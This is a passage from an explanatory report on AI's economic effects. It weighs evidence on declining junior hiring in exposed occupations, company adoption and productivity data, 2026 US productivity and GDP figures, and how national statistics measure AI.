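**Remote work.** New staff are harder to train from a distance, and jobs that people can do from home are often exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted less hiring of young people.

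British job adverts give some support to the remote-work explanation. Henseke and colleagues found that new adverts shifted away from exposed occupations after 2022 under all nine sets of exposure scores, each produced by a different AI model. After they allowed for remote work, adverts shifted towards exposed occupations under seven of the nine sets. Remote work therefore remains a serious rival explanation, though it explains little in the payroll data.

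**Education.** Allowing for education halves the gap. With all three factors included, the estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. It isn't clear which figure is better. The smaller one is better if the pandemic damaged graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also find that, in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so problems among graduates can't fully explain the gap.

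**Declines that began before ChatGPT.** Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, then began falling in mid-2020. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it was back at its 2018 and 2019 level. The researchers argue that a return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for another 17 points. That rules out a simple return to normal, but some other lasting change could have started during the pandemic and continued. Brynjolfsson left the cause open when he told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

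**Choice of exposure score.** Five other exposure measures give similar results, with falls in employment of 10% to 13% among young workers in the most exposed fifth. Exposure scores tend to agree because they all separate desk work from physical work, so the falls may reflect a decline in young people's office jobs for reasons other than AI. Scores built from usage logs are less stable. In Yin and Ogut's employment study, a typical increase in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest release of Claude data and by 0.22 points with the latest.

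William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed, blame the business cycle for the gap in young workers' employment between jobs more and less exposed to AI. When firms neither hire nor fire much, people looking for a first job suffer most. Because exposed jobs more often require a degree, more people enter them at 22 or later, so a general hiring freeze could look like an effect of AI in that age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

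### Whether ADP's firms represent the country

The payroll sample contains few very small firms, and its main results exclude new firms because they track the same firms throughout. If a graduate who would once have joined a large bank joins a start-up instead, the records show one fewer job at the bank but miss her job at the start-up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

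The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference, but not all of it. The researchers report that a Census Bureau study using government records found the same general pattern by age and industry. The shortfall is probably real in office industries, but we shouldn't apply the 19% to all young Americans in exposed occupations.

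### Why both studies can be right

The Danish pay results and the American employment results are compatible. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who were working in 2024, while the American shortfall comes mostly from firms hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little effect on the pay of those who had jobs.

The Danish comparison of workplaces is a harder test because it includes hiring. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in both Denmark and the United States, but Danish records show that the fall was no worse at firms that encouraged AI. The American researchers can't make this comparison because ADP doesn't reveal the firms' identities.

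Both findings could still be correct if firms cut junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they use it yet. American firms may also have responded differently from Danish ones. The later American data cover another 18 months, when models were much better, but this can't explain the whole difference, since the payroll gap was already 13 points in 2024. The Danish study is therefore a good reason to doubt that firms' use of AI caused the early part of the American decline, but it is not evidence about 2025 or 2026. A Brookings review of the research judged the evidence inconclusive and called claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

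### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, compares employment with its past trend. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more, if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The report says that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

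About half of the gap is a fall in employment of 700,000 jobs since April 2023. The other half is growth that was expected from the trend but did not happen. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed across the wider economy.

RAISE US is a nonprofit that funds retraining for workers affected by AI. It started with more than $500 million, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its purpose gives it a reason to emphasise the problem, but the report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

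The gap between actual employment and its trend depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, calculated a gap of 3 million jobs across finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. He assumed that employment would keep growing by 1.9% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019. At 1.4%, the gap in early 2026 would have been about 1.9 million.

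Even measured against the right trend, the gap couldn't identify AI as the cause, because it combines the effects of everything that has changed. If employment grows by 1% a year instead of 1.9%, the gap widens each year, whether the reason is AI, work moving abroad or fewer new graduates. So Levanon's argument that a temporary shock would have produced a narrowing gap, while this one is widening, doesn't single out AI. He has a stronger answer to the idea that technology firms had hired too many people, since the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of his gap.

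The timing also suggests that AI was not the original cause. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, and around the end of that year only about 5% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also dates the job cuts to long before advances in AI threatened such losses. AI may since have taken over from other causes, but a single national trend can't show when or to what extent.

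A gap in total employment also cannot show that firms stopped hiring, because the total is the same whether a company dismisses ten people or does not replace ten who leave. ADP's separate records of people joining and leaving are better evidence of whether firms had stopped hiring.

### Who would notice first

A 10% fall in junior employment can mean a much larger fall in entry-level openings. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and 30 of them leave or are promoted each year. It normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 20 because of AI, it ends the year with 90, and nobody has lost a job. The remaining analysts may hardly notice, but applicants find a third fewer openings.

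Surveys of employees can easily miss a drop in hiring. In a Danish survey, 97.7% of chatbot users said AI hadn't affected their earnings, but all of them had jobs. Employees may notice the drop later, when they look for another job and find fewer firms hiring, or when they have no junior colleague to take on routine work.

People who already have jobs may not stay protected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. In the payroll data, though, the change has so far mostly affected young job seekers.

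## Company accounts and national productivity figures

If AI lets people get more done, the gain should eventually appear in company accounts as more revenue per employee, and in national statistics as more output per hour. So far the company evidence is mixed. American productivity is growing a little faster than its long-run average, but AI is only one of several possible reasons.

### What large companies' accounts show

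Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American companies, between 2016 and 2025:

1. Software pulled every paragraph that mentions AI out of each company's annual report to the US securities regulator.
2. An OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, scored the company's adoption from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI runs deep in its strategy and operations).
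3. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all companies in the same year.

For 2024, FedEx scored 4 and the retailer Best Buy scored 2. In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022, and two thirds of them were technology companies. The table gives the results for companies outside technology, compared with having no AI:

| Stage of adoption | Revenue per employee | Profit margin |
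|---|---|---|
| Exploring | −4.1% | −1.7 points |
| Pilot | −4.3% | −2.7 points |
| Used in production | −1.2% | +2.4 points |
| Deep integration | −0.1% | +12.6 points |

Companies in the first two stages had clearly lower revenue per employee than companies without AI, while those in the last two were no different from them. This could be the first half of a J-curve or, as the researchers mention, companies may turn to AI when their staff are becoming less productive. The large profit gain at the bottom of the table comes from only 19 companies.

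The finding of "no link" is also weaker than it sounds. For deeply integrated companies outside technology, the margin of error runs from about 8% lower revenue per employee to 7% higher. A 5% gain could easily have gone undetected, and that would be very good news for any company.

Revenue per employee is also a rough measure of productivity. A company that replaces its cleaners with a contractor raises it without producing more, and a company that uses AI to cut its costs and then its prices may not raise it at all. The adoption scores depend on what companies choose to disclose. Across industries, they correlate well with the Census Bureau's survey (0.76) and Ramp's payment data (0.87), but that doesn't show they are right for individual companies such as Apple, which gets the lowest score in every year.

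### Productive firms adopt first

Simple comparisons between firms make AI look better than this. Goldschlag reports that in an earlier Census Bureau survey, firms using AI had higher labour productivity and paid higher wages. But that survey predates ChatGPT, when very few firms used AI and those that did were unusual.

Suppose well-run firms produce $300,000 per employee and the rest produce $200,000, and only the well-run firms buy AI. Adopters will then look 50% more productive even if the AI does nothing. Comparing each firm with its own past removes this gap, but it doesn't help if firms buy AI just as they start to grow for some other reason.

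Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and co-authors from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank tried to deal with this using data on more than 12,000 firms. They predicted each European firm's AI use from the adoption rate of similar American firms, which the European firm's management can't have influenced. They estimated that AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4% without reducing employment, with the gains going mostly to medium and large firms. However, a boom in an industry such as software would raise both American adoption and European productivity, so the method could wrongly attribute the productivity gains to AI.

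The 4% gain found in Europe is within the American margin of error, so the two results don't really conflict. If American firms that use AI also gained 4%, national productivity would be about 1.3% higher than without AI, because those firms employed about 32% of workers in late 2025.

### The 2026 productivity figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated that labour productivity in businesses outside farming rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Within the quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). BLS then raised the two estimates to 2.4% and 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

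The size of that revision is a good reason not to read much into one quarter. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so it magnifies small errors. Productivity rose by about 1.2% in the quarter, while the first estimate implied about 0.9%. That correction of 0.3 percentage points moved the annual rate by 1.3 points.

A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, productivity also grew at an annual rate of 4.9% on the first estimate, but it was only 1.9% higher than in the same quarter of 2024, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows that GDP growth fell to 0.2% in the next quarter, so the third quarter was not the start of a boom. In the latest figures, productivity rose by 2.4% over the year and grew at annual rates of 2.1% and 4.9% in the last two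 quarters, so growth in the first two must have averaged only about 1.3%.

Longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | about 2.1% |
| 2007 to 2019 | about 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to end of 2025 | 2.2% |
| Early 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

The 2.2% figure comes from BLS and the 2.7% figure from Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. Productivity growth is about a percentage point faster than in the 2010s, but growth in that decade was unusually slow. A rate of 2.4% is slightly better than normal for the period since 1947.

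### Building AI and using AI

AI affects GDP in two ways. Company spending on data centres, chips and software counts as investment as soon as it happens. Separately, people who use AI may produce more per hour. Most claims that AI is driving American growth are about the investment.

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment, consumer spending, government spending and imports all rose. In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

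GDP counts only what a country produces, so spending on imported equipment doesn't add to it. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, statisticians subtract $60 million of imports, and GDP rises by $40 million. In the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison excludes data centre construction, which is mostly domestic.

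Whether an analyst subtracts imports explains much of the disagreement about AI's share of growth:

- James Knightley of the bank ING calculates that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports.
- Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* sets this against the view of Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, who said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.
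- Three Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Net imports of computers and parts alone took off 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

The Fed economists' estimate is the most useful of these because it covers data centres and power as well as computers, and takes account of imports. They add that the national accounts have no separate line for AI, so every such estimate depends on what the analyst includes.

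The building boom also takes workers and materials from other projects. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that some businesses can't find construction workers. Some of AI's apparent contribution therefore replaces other investment.

None of this shows whether AI is useful, because building a data centre adds the same amount to that year's GDP even if the centre is never used.

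### From time saved to output

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much AI use could be adding to productivity:

productivity gain ≈ share of workers using AI × share of their hours saved × share of the saved time that becomes output

The first two numbers can come from the Real-Time Population Survey. In November 2025, 35% of workers said they had used AI in the previous week. This is the right share to use, rather than the 41% who use AI at all, because the survey's question about time savings also covers the previous week. In the November 2024 survey, workers who had used AI in the previous week said it had saved them 5.4% of their hours on average, a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

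Multiplying 35% by 5.4% gives a saving of 1.9% of all working hours. The rest depends on what people do with that time:

| Share of saved time that becomes output | Productivity gain by late 2025 | Gain per year since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.9% | 0.6 points |
| Half | 0.9% | 0.3 points |
| A quarter | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| None | 0 | 0 |

No survey measures this last share well. Most Danish chatbot users said they put the time into other tasks, but some of those tasks may not have been useful, such as writing a report nobody needed. The employees who spent their saved hours walking their dogs while officially at work added nothing to output. If they had gone home early and their employer had recorded fewer hours, output per hour would have risen even though output hadn't. Among developers on GitHub, published versions rose far less than code changes did, so a large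 part of a gain can disappear before it reaches a customer.

The hours saved are also uncertain. They come from workers' own estimates, which may be too high, since METR's developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. But the saving of 5.4% per user may now be too low, because it dates from before coding agents became common. If half of all workers used AI and each saved twice as much time, the maximum gain across all workers would also be 5.4%. Spread over two or three years, a gain of that size would be hard to miss in the national figures.

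### Whether AI explains the recent growth

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Statisticians had just removed about 403,000 jobs from their count for 2025 without finding a matching loss of output, which implied that each worker had produced more. He thought businesses were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

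Official productivity data later supported what Brynjolfsson said about labour. BLS revised hours worked down in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. But Brynjolfsson also relied on an estimate that GDP was growing at 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, and the official figure is now 0.2%.

The timing is a bigger problem for Batten's argument. He dates the faster productivity growth to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, but even at the end of that year only about 5% of American firms said they used AI. Something else must have started the improvement and may still be contributing to it.

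Other economists explain strong productivity without mentioning AI. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Courtney Shupert of MacroPolicy Perspectives points to strong output. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics points to weak hiring and a slowly growing labour force, which have held down total hours worked.

This describes the two halves of the productivity calculation more than it explains the result. If firms are hiring fewer people, we still need to know how they produce more. One possibility is that firms with few new recruits have a more experienced workforce on average, and experienced people produce more per hour. AI could contribute to this if it is the reason firms hire fewer juniors. But a frozen job market can also reduce productivity. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo says in the same article that people who stay in their jobs miss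 the chance to move to ones that suit them better.

The AI boom could also raise productivity without anyone using AI. Baker attributes the strong growth in consumer spending to rising share prices, which he considers an AI bubble. When demand is strong, shops and restaurants often serve more customers with the staff they already have, so output per hour rises. This gain would disappear if share prices fell.

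Since 2023, productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster than it did in the 2010s. The time-savings calculation suggests that AI use could explain part of this: 0.6 points if every saved minute became output, and about 0.3 points if half did. A contribution of a few tenths of a point would be a good start for such a new technology, but the national figures can't confirm it, because ordinary revisions to them are just as large.

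Comparing industries should eventually be more revealing. If AI is raising productivity growth, the increase should be largest in industries that use it heavily, such as information and finance. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 showed manufacturing productivity growing at a 0.3% rate, compared with 3.6% for all businesses. This fits the AI explanation, but manufacturing productivity had already been weak for more than a decade.

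### What the national statistics get wrong

National statistics could also be missing some of AI's effects or exaggerating them.

**Free and better services.** GDP values services at the price people pay. Someone who writes a simple will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500 reduces GDP by $500, although she still has a will. If the lawyer uses AI to write a clearer will for the same fee, GDP doesn't change. GDP understates the benefit in both cases.

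**Spending on reorganisation.** As the J-curve shows, leaving out the value of reorganised work makes measured growth too low at first and too high later. The Atlanta Fed survey's figure of $280 billion for AI-related intangible spending in 2026 is a little under 1% of GDP, and the official figures already include some of it, such as software. Year-to-year changes in the uncounted part distort measured growth. If that part rose by $100 billion in a year, measured growth would be about 0.3 percentage points too low.

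Statisticians measure output growth by dividing spending by a price index, so an error in the index causes an error in measured output. The services that firms buy to get AI working are especially hard to price. Suppose a consultancy charges $100,000 to connect an AI agent to a company's records. A year later it charges the same, but the new agent handles twice as many kinds of request. If the price index follows consultants' hourly rates, measured output won't include this doubling of what the customer got.

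Statisticians could also overstate AI companies' output by treating each token as a unit of output. Within four weeks this autumn, firms using Ramp's cost tracker increased their token purchases by 37% but their spending on tokens by only 9%. Counting tokens would suggest that AI companies had produced 37% more. But newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question, so the amount of work customers got may have grown by much less than 37%.

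Wrong prices matter less for the national total when one American firm sells AI to another. If statisticians overstate what the seller produced, they also overstate what the buyer used up, and the two errors largely cancel out. They don't cancel out when consumers or foreign customers buy the AI, or when a firm records its purchase as an investment.
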